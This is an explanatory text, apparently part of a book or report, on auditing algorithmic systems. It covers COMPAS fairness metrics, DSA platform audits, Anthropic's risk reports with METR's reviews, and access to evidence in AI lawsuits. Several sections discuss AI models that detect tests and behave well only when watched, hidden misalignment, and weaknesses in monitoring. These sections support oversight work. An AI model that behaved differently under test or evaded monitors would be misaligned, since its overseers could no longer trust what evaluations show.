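ProPublica concluded that the risk-scoring tool COMPAS was biased, because black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the tool was unbiased because its predictions were correct about equally often for both groups. ProPublica answered that things look very different to the people the tool wrongly labels as future criminals.

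Both sides were describing the same table, and no tool could easily have satisfied both. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 50% of the first group and 40% of the second will reoffend. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

- In the first group, 500 people will reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Since those 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, it must also flag 200 people who won't reoffend. That is 40% of the 500 who won't.
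- In the second group, 400 people will reoffend and the tool flags 240 of them. It must also flag 160 people who won't reoffend, which is 27% of the 600 who won't.

The tool is equally reliable for both groups on Northpointe's measure, and an innocent person in the first group is still much more likely to be flagged. In general, if b is the share of a group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who do so, and t is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, then:

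False positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × t

Suppose two groups have different base rates, meaning that the share of people who should be flagged differs between them. If a tool has the same precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and the same true positive rate for both groups, its false positive rates must differ, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. For any other tool, equalising the false positive rates means making the precision or the true positive rate unequal.

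Zaccour and colleagues think methodological disputes like this one arise largely because auditors have too little access. Better access would have helped with some of the objections to ProPublica's data, but it would not have settled this dispute. Northpointe's full source code would not have changed the arithmetic, and someone would still have had to decide which error mattered more, preferably before seeing the results.

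The hiring tool's vendor could use Northpointe's defence by showing that the women its tool recommends do no better as managers than the men. If the tool held women to a stricter standard, one might expect the women it recommends to do better. An auditor whose agreed criterion is the selection rate could reply that performance as a manager is a separate question, but an auditor who hadn't agreed a criterion would be in a weaker position.

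### When the sample is in doubt

ProPublica's records also had errors. Reporters matched people by name and date of birth, and when they checked a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% were wrong. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a reanalysis, found a bigger mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year sample. The sample included too many reoffenders, which raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

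The flaw in ProPublica's sample did surprisingly little damage to its main finding. ProPublica calculated the false positive rate only among people who didn't reoffend, and the false negative rate only among people who did, so having too many of one kind barely affected either rate. The share of flagged people who reoffend does depend on the proportion of reoffenders in the sample, and Northpointe had based its defence on that kind of figure. An auditor who discovers a flaw in the sample should therefore work out which results depend on it before discarding them all.

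The obvious weakness in the evidence about the hiring tool is the blank forms. Suppose that besides the 1,000 men and 1,000 women, another 400 applicants left their sex blank, and 120 of them got through. If all 120 were men and the other 280 were women, the true ratio would be 0.50. If all 120 were women and the other 280 were men, women would have got through more often than men. Neither extreme is likely, but the z-score of 3.02 doesn't reflect either possibility because it accounts only for chance variation.

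Cen and Alur note that New York's rules forbid auditors from guessing missing answers from applicants' first names, so the auditor has to leave applicants who left answers blank out of the comparison. The best remaining option is to report how much the missing answers could change the result, and check whether those applicants otherwise resemble the rest.

Employers can also object that the applicants were unusual. Under the EEOC's guidelines, a large gap may not count as adverse impact if a recruitment drive aimed at women or minorities brought in applicants who aren't typical of the normal pool. For small samples, the guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. That can increase the sample from 200 applicants to 1,000, provided the tool and the cut-off stayed the same throughout.

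### When the tested system isn't the one people use

A company can accept the auditor's measure and sample but reply that it has since replaced the tool. The auditor's simplest response is to run the same test again, so auditors have good reason to keep their code and list of inputs. If the fault is gone, the old finding may still matter to the people the earlier version rejected.

Other failures are harder to notice because the audit itself shows no sign of a problem. In fairwashing, an auditee makes an unfair system appear fair, for instance by giving a false explanation of its decisions or by giving an auditor different answers from the ones it gives users. Le Merrer and colleagues describe how an auditor can catch a false explanation by submitting two profiles that are identical except for race. If the decisions differ, an explanation that leaves out race is incomplete. They compare this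 to campaigners sending testers to nightclub doors.

The test assumes that the auditor sees real decisions. A vendor that recognised the auditor's account could return matching scores for both applications and still treat ordinary applicants differently. As the experiment on manipulated answers showed, more queries don't help if the auditor can see only the answers.

A system can also behave differently during a test without anyone replacing it. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had installed software in diesel cars to detect official emissions tests, from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and to switch the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. The laboratory measurements were correct, but emissions were higher in normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road.

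Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests. An AI model might learn to do something similar in training without its developer intending or knowing it. If test questions look different from ordinary ones, and the model was rewarded for behaving well on them, it may behave well mainly when a conversation looks like a test. The auditor wants to know how the model behaves in use but has only a sample of its behaviour under test. Enlarging that sample only makes the auditor more certain about how the model behaves under test.

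### Tying the audited model to the deployed one

The chain and the vendor could take several steps to show that the tool in the audit is the one applicants face.

The cheapest way to track which model produced a score is to log versions. A program called a hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint. Changing a single weight in the model changes the fingerprint. The vendor can register the audited model's fingerprint with an outsider, then record the fingerprint of the model in use beside every score. A dishonest vendor could still write the registered fingerprint next to a score that came from another model. Huawei's inspectors had similar difficulty matching source code to working networks.

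Unannounced tests check whether a system behaves the same way in ordinary use as it does in an official test. The auditor sends the same applications through the official test page and through the chain's public website, under ordinary-looking names. If the tool always gives the same score to the same application, a single mismatch shows that something differs between the two. Chatbots' answers vary, so an auditor would compare rates instead. If a chatbot refused 95% of 200 dangerous requests in the official test and 85% of 200 in ordinary use, the z-score for the difference would be about 3.3. The auditor would know that the chatbot's behaviour differed, but not whether the company had switched models or the model had detected the test.

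Hardware attestation relies on a processor with a protected area and a secret key that the manufacturer built in. When the machine starts the tool, the processor takes a fingerprint of the software, which can include the model's weights, and signs it with the key. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature. The vendor can't forge the signature without breaking the chip's security, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such chips. The vendor could also run the audited model on one machine and send most applicants to another machine that runs a different model.

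A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor rely on mathematics instead of trusting the chip. The vendor first publishes a commitment to the model, which identifies the model like a fingerprint but reveals nothing about its weights. For each score, the vendor then produces a proof that the committed model computed that score from the given application. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights, which makes the method attractive to companies with trade secrets.

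| Method | What it proves | Cost | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged versions | A file matches the one the auditor examined | Very low | That the logged file produced the recorded score |
| Unannounced tests | Whether the auditor gets the same treatment as ordinary users on the inputs tried | Low per query, but the auditor needs realistic identities and may break the site's terms | Why the treatment differs, and what happens on other inputs |
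| Hardware attestation | A particular machine loaded the approved software | Suitable chips, extra engineering and usually a modest loss of speed | That the chip is secure and that every user's request goes to it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced a particular output from a particular input | Far more computing than producing the output, especially for large models | That the input was genuine, and that nobody changed the output afterwards |

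The computation that zero-knowledge proofs require is less of a problem if the auditor needs only a sample. Suppose the vendor has to commit to each application and its score when it produces the score, and the auditor later picks 150 at random and demands proofs. If 2% of the scores came from an unapproved model, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The vendor can't prepare for this because it doesn't know in advance which scores the auditor will pick.

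These methods don't show that the approved model is fair, and they cover only the part of the process that someone has registered. A proof about the scoring model wouldn't reveal that the chain had raised its cut-off, or that another company's language model had started summarising CVs differently.

Proving a model's identity doesn't solve the problem of models recognizing tests either, because a model can behave well in the test and badly afterwards while its file and fingerprint stay the same. The auditor needs tests that the model can't tell from ordinary use, or evidence from inside the model. For the hiring tool, ordinary use is fairly easy to reproduce, since the auditor can rerun last year's real applications and mix new ones into the chain's daily intake. Ordinary use is much harder to reproduce for an AI agent that works for hours on a company's own systems, where a convincing test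 might need a copy of the whole company.

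## Proving that a system is safe or complies

Suppose the hiring tool's auditor has rerun last year's applications, sent test applications through the chain's website, and found nothing wrong. If the vendor then asks for a certificate saying that the tool never treats anyone differently because of their sex, the auditor can't sign it on this evidence. Two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and get different scores would prove a fault, but matching scores on the pairs tested don't rule out a mismatch in an untested pair. If the questionnaire has 40 yes-or-no questions, there are about a trillion ways to fill it in, and the auditor has tried a few thousand.

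Auditors can use passed tests to put an upper limit on how often a system is likely to fail. If a system fails each test with probability p, the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 passes with no failures, an auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about once in 1,000 times. A chatbot that answers a million requests a day could meet that standard and still fail almost 1,000 times a day. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both.

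Claims about averages are easier to establish than claims that the tool *never* does something. With enough applicants, the auditor can show that women's selection rate is at least four-fifths of men's. A "never" claim covers every applicant, including people who haven't applied yet. Many legal duties and safety claims are of this second kind.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants have long had to vouch for things they can't check completely, since nobody can re-examine every invoice at a large company. They give assurance, a stated degree of confidence that something meets a criterion. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, defines two levels of assurance.

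Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, but not certainty. The accountant gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, such as "the company complied with the rule in all material respects". "Material" means important enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the report.

For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The accountant words the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the company broke the rule. For the hiring tool, limited assurance might involve interviewing the vendor's staff and checking that the figures in its records are consistent. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also trace a sample of scores back to the original applications and run those applications through the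 tool again.

Auditors often break down the risk of missing a problem into three parts. For example, if there is a 40% chance that a breach occurs, a 50% chance that the company's own controls miss it, and a 25% chance that the auditor's tests miss it too (the detection risk), the chance that all three happen is 5% (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25). Financial auditors can base the detection risk on long experience of how often their tests miss errors. For many AI systems nobody knows the detection risk, so an auditor may have no good way to tell whether their work justifies reasonable assurance.

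### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

The yearly audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms were an early large-scale attempt to apply accountants' methods to AI systems. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines four of the first reports, published in late 2024 and covering August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok.

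All four audits followed ISAE 3000, which gives auditors five ways to collect evidence. They can inspect records or samples of code, watch staff carry out a procedure, question people who know the system, ask outsiders for confirmation, and repeat a procedure themselves. These techniques work well for a rule such as "two managers must approve every payment", because such a control usually works the same way from day to day. A social media feed, however, keeps changing as the platform retrains it and tests new versions.

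The researchers compared how the auditors checked three duties. Platforms must let users change how the feed chooses content and must offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. They must not show ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. They also must not target ads by profiling people on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
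|---|---|---|---|
| Give users control over the feed | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence about all the changes made to the feed during the period |
| No profiling-based ads for minors | Said it had validated how YouTube separates minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users state as "reasonable certainty"; Meta shows no ads to users it identifies as minors | Left TikTok's ability to determine age unexamined |
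| No ads targeted using sensitive data | Checked that advertisers can't select such categories | Pointed to a contract that makes someone else responsible for an advertiser's data | Tested whether the system blocks ads containing banned keywords |

A control that did nothing could have passed the check EY described for Facebook and Instagram, but not the one for YouTube. None of the three checks on sensitive data would have caught a system that found the same people indirectly, for example by showing an ad for a diabetes drug to everyone who watches videos about blood sugar.

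KPMG reached negative conclusions where it admitted that it lacked evidence, while EY reached positive ones on questions that were about as hard to answer. Solarova and colleagues suspect that the results reflect the auditors' choice of method more than any difference between the platforms. The law gives auditors wide discretion, since its detailed rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable but set no threshold for any of these.

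KPMG's statement about TikTok's feed means only that it couldn't confirm that the controls had worked for the whole period. Inspecting them once would not have been enough to confirm this, and KPMG would probably have needed a log of every change to the system, with test results for each version. The statement doesn't show that TikTok's controls were worse than Facebook's, though a reader who compares the conclusions without reading the reasons could easily think so.

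The comparison is limited because Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and EY may have described stronger tests in confidential annexes. Four reports from two firms are also too few to show a general link between frankness and bad results.

#### Testing with simulated users

To supplement these audits, the researchers propose automated accounts that behave like users over days or weeks. In their example, one set of accounts simulates users aged 14 to 17 and another simulates users aged 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests. Each account watches videos on its assigned topic for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditor then counts the ads that match the topic. If the minors don't see significantly fewer of these ads than the adults, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

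Automated accounts would show what the system does, which is clearly better than reading about what its designers intended. But the proposed criterion, which clears a platform if the study finds a significant difference in profiling between minors and adults, is a poor one. A study with too few accounts might find no significant difference even on a platform that obeys the law, and the auditor would wrongly fail it. A large study would clear a platform that profiled minors half as much as adults, although the law bans showing known minors any ads based on profiling.

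Comparing minors with each other would be better. If a platform ignores what minors watch when choosing ads, those who watch gaming videos should see about as many gaming ads as those who watch beauty videos. The auditor could decide in advance how large a difference to tolerate, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Ruling that out would be positive evidence of compliance, at least for the kinds of user tested.

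Auditors also can't use simulated users to find out whether a platform handles complaints properly or has secured its data. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge this and add that simulated behaviour is often artificial.

#### Choosing what to sample

The audits must also cover how platforms handle broad risks, such as the spread of illegal content. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU's rules require a "reasonable level of assurance" about the controls against these risks. Auditors must use samples that keep detection risk low, and must justify the size of each sample and their sampling method.

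The timing of a sample matters as much as its size. Posts collected before moderation show what people upload, while posts collected afterwards show what other users see. An auditor who has only posts collected after moderation can't tell whether the platform is deleting lawful posts, because the deleted posts aren't in the sample.

Rare content is also easy to miss in a random sample. Sekwenz and colleagues therefore recommend designing samples around each risk and having people with legal knowledge assess the content. An auditor who samples more heavily where violations are likely will find more of them, but has to correct for this before estimating how common they are on the whole platform. Solarova and colleagues cite research which found that, in the first round of audits, sampling methods varied widely and some firms relied heavily on the platforms' own figures.

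In 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which give later auditors more specific measures to check than the Act's general duty to keep children safe. Such guidelines can lead auditors to use more similar criteria, but an auditor still needs evidence from the whole year to determine whether a feed complied all year.

### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report also need to know how much the auditor accepted without checking. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear in audits of frontier developers.

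Level 1 is roughly the best of current practice. An outside auditor examines particular systems with limited time and access. The audit can catch mistakes and unsupported claims, but the auditor has to trust that the company's information is honest and complete. At Level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information and examines the company as well as its models, so they can check more of what the company tells them against its records. They still have to trust the company not to hide or fake records.

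Levels 3 and 4 would progressively remove that dependence. Auditors would monitor the company continuously and use methods designed to withstand deception. Level 4 would be strong enough to support a treaty between countries that don't trust each other. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider Levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

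To rule out deception, an auditor needs evidence the company couldn't have faked. Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can link an output to a registered model, but a Level 4 auditor would also have to show that the company wasn't running an unregistered model elsewhere. That might mean accounting for all of the company's computer chips.

Even Level 4 would mainly solve the problem of a company being dishonest. An honest company may not know whether its model is safe, and in that case an auditor could verify every record and still not know either.

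### Anthropic's case that its models are safe

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argues in detail that the company's own models were safe. It concludes that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk of the models acting in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the conclusion.

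The argument had become much longer by August 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes a long section to misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It makes eight main claims, which fit together roughly as follows:

- The models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed, and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations may exist, but the expected harm is low.
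- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent it in most of the cases considered.
- Anthropic has considered the right threats, and the risk that someone deliberately built a misaligned model is low.

Anthropic bases its claim that unnoticed, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four weaker claims. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of these models after training each lead it to consider such misalignment unlikely. Its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour and the way it trained these models each lead it to consider such misalignment somewhat unlikely.

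Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and each piece of evidence is twice as likely if the model is aligned. Four independent pieces reduce that chance to about 1.5%. If all four could be wrong for the same reason, they may reduce it little more than a single piece would, and a single piece reduces it only to about 11%.

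Models' ability to recognise tests could be a weakness of this kind. A misaligned model that knew when it was being tested would look good in Anthropic's assessment. If earlier models had done the same, their results would also have falsely reassured the company. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, saying models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also says that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

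*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the 186-page document, notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had also raised a risk rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. During those months, the company would have told anyone relying on the classifier, in good faith, that it fully worked when it didn't.

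### METR's October 2026 review

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section for METR. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July, as Anthropic had concluded, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". These judgements are compatible because METR agreed mainly for a different reason, which was that it thought the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if they were misaligned. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

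The argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm is easier to test than the argument that it is safe because it is well aligned. A tester can give the model a hard task and see whether it succeeds, although the result would be unreliable if the model hid its abilities. The argument from limited ability has to be made again for each more capable model, and at some point it will no longer be true. If nobody has by then found a convincing way to show that a model is well aligned, the case for safety will depend on the safeguards.

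The most serious gap was information about detection risk. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher level of risk if there were one. If a dangerous model would probably get the same test results as a safe one, passing the tests is weak evidence that a model is safe. To measure detection risk, Anthropic could plant known faults in models and count how many its assessment catches, as researchers did in the auditing games. It would still be uncertain whether the assessment could catch kinds of misalignment that nobody has thought to plant.

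The reviewers also had only a company's report to go on, unlike the assessors in METR's pilot with four developers. They therefore could not check raw transcripts or rerun the experiments.

#### What the public version left out

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Monitoring is an important part of the argument because Anthropic relies on it to prevent harm from misalignment it has failed to remove. There was already some reason to doubt the monitoring, since METR had reported in March 2026 that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

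Anthropic may well have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because a list of missed cases could help someone evade the monitors. But the omission made the company's safeguards look better than they were, and someone who read only the public report could not have corrected for it.

Something similar happened with the report's section on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI had not yet doubled the speed. The private version gave a central estimate of just under double and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement accurately summarized the central estimate but left out most of the uncertainty.

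### Earlier reviews and Anthropic's response

METR reviewed four of Anthropic's risk arguments in 2026. Each time, it agreed that the risk was low or very low but had reservations about the evidence.

| Review | Anthropic's argument | METR's view of the conclusion | METR's view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage | Agreed | Mostly clear, but several supporting claims were weak |
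| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models pose very little catastrophic risk by automating research | Agreed | Did not adequately support the conclusion |
| October 2026 | The risk from misalignment in July's models is low | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026 | The risk from July's models automating research is low | Agreed, but thought they might have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold | Much of it was open to several interpretations |

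In March, METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over its alignment assessment, which METR thought might be less reliable because Opus 4.6 could tell when someone was testing it (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) treats the weeks of public use without a major incident as somewhat reassuring. This evidence is useful because it comes from real use, but it includes only incidents that somebody noticed, and noticing can take months. Anthropic did not discover a January 2026 hacking incident until August.

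The evidence was weaker in May. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's case relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had agreed, as many as 17% of its staff could have disagreed. And a unanimous staff could still be wrong about what a model can do. METR agreed with the conclusion partly because it had seen non-public material, including some from its earlier review. Readers of the report hadn't seen that material, so they had less reason to agree.

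These reviews don't fit neatly into either of the accountants' levels of assurance. METR's agreement isn't reasonable assurance, even though it reads like a positive opinion, because METR says the evidence was inadequate. It isn't limited assurance either, because several things that weakened Anthropic's case had come to METR's attention. It is closest to an expert's best guess, which can help someone who has to make a decision but shouldn't be treated as a certificate.

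Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to verify companies' safety claims. Cotra adds that even good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong, looking for new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other experts could then judge the investigators as well as the companies.

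How much weight METR's agreement deserves also depends on its independence. Gyges points out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR discloses, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Ties like these could disqualify an accountant from an audit. They are a better reason to discount METR's reassurance than its criticism, since a reviewer who wanted to please the company would be unlikely to call Anthropic's report far from adequate.

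Anthropic has responded mostly by revising its reports and widening METR's access. It gave METR a new version of the sabotage report during the March review, and METR reviewed both versions. The METR staff who now work inside the company can look for evidence that Jurkovic and colleagues didn't have, such as transcripts of the cases where monitoring failed. Finding out how often Anthropic's tests miss a misaligned model will take new experiments as well as access to old records.

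## Proof in court

METR's staff can look for evidence inside Anthropic because the company agreed to let them in, but a court can order a company to hand over evidence without its agreement. Suppose the retail chain rejects a woman who met every stated requirement for a job, and she hears from other applicants that few women got an interview. If she sues, her lawyers will want much the same information as the hiring tool's auditor, but they will have to get it from opponents who are trying to win the case.

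### How evidence reaches a judge

In the United States, a civil case begins with a complaint, in which the claimant sets out facts that make the claim plausible. If the judge doesn't dismiss it, the case moves to discovery, when each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other. Under the federal rules, the material must be relevant and "proportional to the needs of the case", so judges weigh its likely value against the cost of producing it. They can also issue a protective order restricting who sees sensitive material. Companies outside the lawsuit, as the vendor would be if the applicant sued only the chain, have stronger protection against these demands.

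The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence and persuade whoever decides the facts. In most civil cases it falls on the claimant, who has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

Evidence is admissible if the judge or jury may consider it. For scientific evidence, some US states use the Frye standard, under which judges consider whether scientists in the field generally accept the method. Federal courts and most states use versions of the Daubert standard, under which judges also consider whether the method can be tested and how often it errs. An expert who finds a fault in the hiring tool therefore has to defend the method they used to find it.

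### The privatization of proof

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) argue in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that many AI cases stall before trial because claimants can't justify access without evidence that something is wrong, which they can't get without access. The chain could tell the rejected applicant that she has no evidence the tool affected her application, while withholding the score and the cut-off that would show whether it did. The researchers call this the "privatization of proof", meaning that a private company controls the evidence and can also demand that claimants justify access to it.

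They acknowledge that companies possessed the evidence against them long before AI. They chose prominent cases and followed the citations from one to another, so their work shows how such disputes unfold but not how common the disputes are. The companies in these cases repeatedly used the same few arguments.

#### "A description of the method is enough"

TrueAllele is a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Criminal defendants have asked for its source code to check for mistakes. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeal court refused to order its disclosure, partly because the defence's expert already understood the method from patents and published articles.

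Software that uses a sound method can still contain a programming mistake. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered the maker of TrueAllele, a DNA program, to produce its code under a protective order. The defence could point to FST, another DNA program, whose code a court had earlier ordered its owner to disclose. Reviewers found that FST left some DNA data out of its calculation, which could overstate the evidence against a defendant. No validation study had revealed this. The New Jersey court noted that TrueAllele's maker or law enforcement agencies had carried out 35 of 36 validation studies, and that the version used in the case was newer than all the studies the prosecution cited.

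The maker had already offered access, but reviewers would have had to work under video surveillance, take only handwritten notes, face an automatic $1 million penalty, and carry $3 million of insurance. The court found that these terms made a meaningful review impossible.

*Pickett* is an exception. Cen and colleagues found 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the two sides disputed access to the source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. They mostly refused regardless of which admissibility standard they used. The three exceptions are fairly recent, and in each the defence could cite errors that independent reviewers had found after gaining access to the code of comparable software. All 24 disputes concerned one product, and most were in state criminal courts, so the figure doesn't predict how often a judge would refuse access to a hiring tool.

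#### "A human made the decision"

In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients and their families say UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to cut off care after hospital stays, although the insurer's policies promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide. UnitedHealth says the tool was only a guide. If a court accepts this at the start of the case, claimants have little basis for asking how the tool works.

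In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of discovery to whether the tool had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. A doctor's signature might have answered that question without showing how free the doctor was to disagree with the tool. The plaintiffs allege that managers set targets to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the tool's prediction and disciplined staff who departed from it. The judge refused the request. As of spring 2026, the plaintiffs had won access to documents about the tool's design and use, but not to its data, rules or source code. For this claim the documents may well be more useful, since source code wouldn't reveal pressure from managers.

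The argument can also break up a group lawsuit, because people who sue together must share a common question. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners say that the insurer's automated tools subjected their claims to more scrutiny than white homeowners' claims. State Farm replies that individual employees handled each claim. Before the homeowners had received any data on individual claims, State Farm asked the court to decide whether they could sue as a group. In June 2025, the court refused to decide that early.

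#### "It is secret, private or too much work"

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles, and other publishers joined the suit. OpenAI withheld details of its training data on commercial grounds. Instead, it gave the publishers' lawyers two virtual machines, known as the sandbox, on which they could search for their clients' articles.

On 14 November 2024, after the publishers' lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, their programs and results disappeared from one of the machines. The publishers say OpenAI's engineers erased them, while OpenAI blames the way the publishers used the machine. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the file names or folder structure, so the publishers could no longer use it to trace where their articles had gone. The publishers had also asked OpenAI to admit or deny facts about individual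 articles, and OpenAI objected that it would have to answer nearly 500 million requests. The two sides eventually agreed to search for web addresses and six-word sequences, which can miss paraphrased passages.

They also fought over users' conversations with ChatGPT, which might show how often it reproduces articles. OpenAI objected, citing its users' privacy. In May 2025 a judge ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation ended by agreement in September. In December the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations.

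In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They say the company hid for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their work (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). If so, OpenAI could have run much of the sandbox search itself. By early November, the judge had still not ruled on whether copyright law permits the training (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

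### Seven advantages and a test for judges

Cen and colleagues identify seven things that AI companies usually have and claimants lack. In the hiring example, they might look like this:

| Source of asymmetry | What the chain and vendor have | What the rejected applicant has |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The tool, perhaps including old versions | Her own result |
| Data | The records the vendor trained the tool on | Public statistics |
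| Documentation | Design decisions, internal tests, their contract | The job advert and the vendor's marketing |
| Logs | Every applicant's score and outcome | Her rejection and other applicants' stories |
| Expertise | The engineers who built the tool | An outside expert, if she can afford one |
| Compute | Enough to run and retrain the tool | Very little |
| Infrastructure | Software for running tests and searching records in bulk | Whatever her expert can build |

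One kind of access may not be enough. Teachers in Houston sued their school district over a program that rated them by their pupils' test scores. Their expert saw some of the source code but still couldn't reproduce the ratings, because each teacher's rating depended on data about all the others. But one kind of access can sometimes replace another, as the experiments with simulated auditors also found, so a judge can grant some kinds without granting all of them. The researchers propose a three-part test for deciding which to grant.

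1. **Asymmetry.** The judge compares what each side has. The request fails if the applicant can already prove her claim, or if she couldn't prove it even with everything the companies have.
2. **Justified access.** The judge identifies a baseline, which is the least access that would let her reproduce the facts behind her claim. Here, that might mean submitting test applications, knowing the cut-off, and seeing an anonymised sample of past applications. Her request passes if its benefit divided by its risk is at least as high as the baseline's.
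3. **Alternatives.** The companies can offer something else, provided it is equally useful for proving her claim and has a ratio of benefit to risk at least as good as that of her request.

In this test, benefit is what the applicant would have to spend to get equivalent access herself, and risk is the companies' potential loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose the baseline access would cost her $300,000 to replicate and carries a 1% chance of exposing a secret worth $3 million. The risk is $30,000, so the ratio of benefit to risk is 10. Last year's scores and outcomes, without names, might have a benefit of $240,000 and a risk of $20,000, a ratio of 12, so that request passes. The source code and weights might have a benefit of $1 million but a 5% chance of exposing secrets worth $10 million, a ratio of 2, so that request fails.

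At the third step, the vendor might offer to have a neutral expert test the tool on the vendor's own machine. This would be a fair substitute only if the machine ran last year's version, not just the current one. A company that values secrecy above all can refuse access and let the judge or jury assume that the withheld evidence would have hurt its case, which lawyers call an adverse inference.

The test would help the applicant, because a plausible claim would entitle her to at least the baseline. Applying it would be harder than doing the arithmetic, because the judge would have to predict what unseen evidence could prove, and mostly the companies know how likely a leak is. Replacement cost is also a poor measure for last year's applicant records, which nobody could recreate at any price. The researchers use replacement cost because nobody knows how likely evidence is to prove a claim until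 someone has examined that evidence.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

Suppose the applicant gets the records and they show that the tool selects women less often. She hasn't won yet. Under Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination, a claim based on unequal outcomes has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
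3. The claimant shows that the employer could have met that need with a less discriminatory alternative, without undue hardship.

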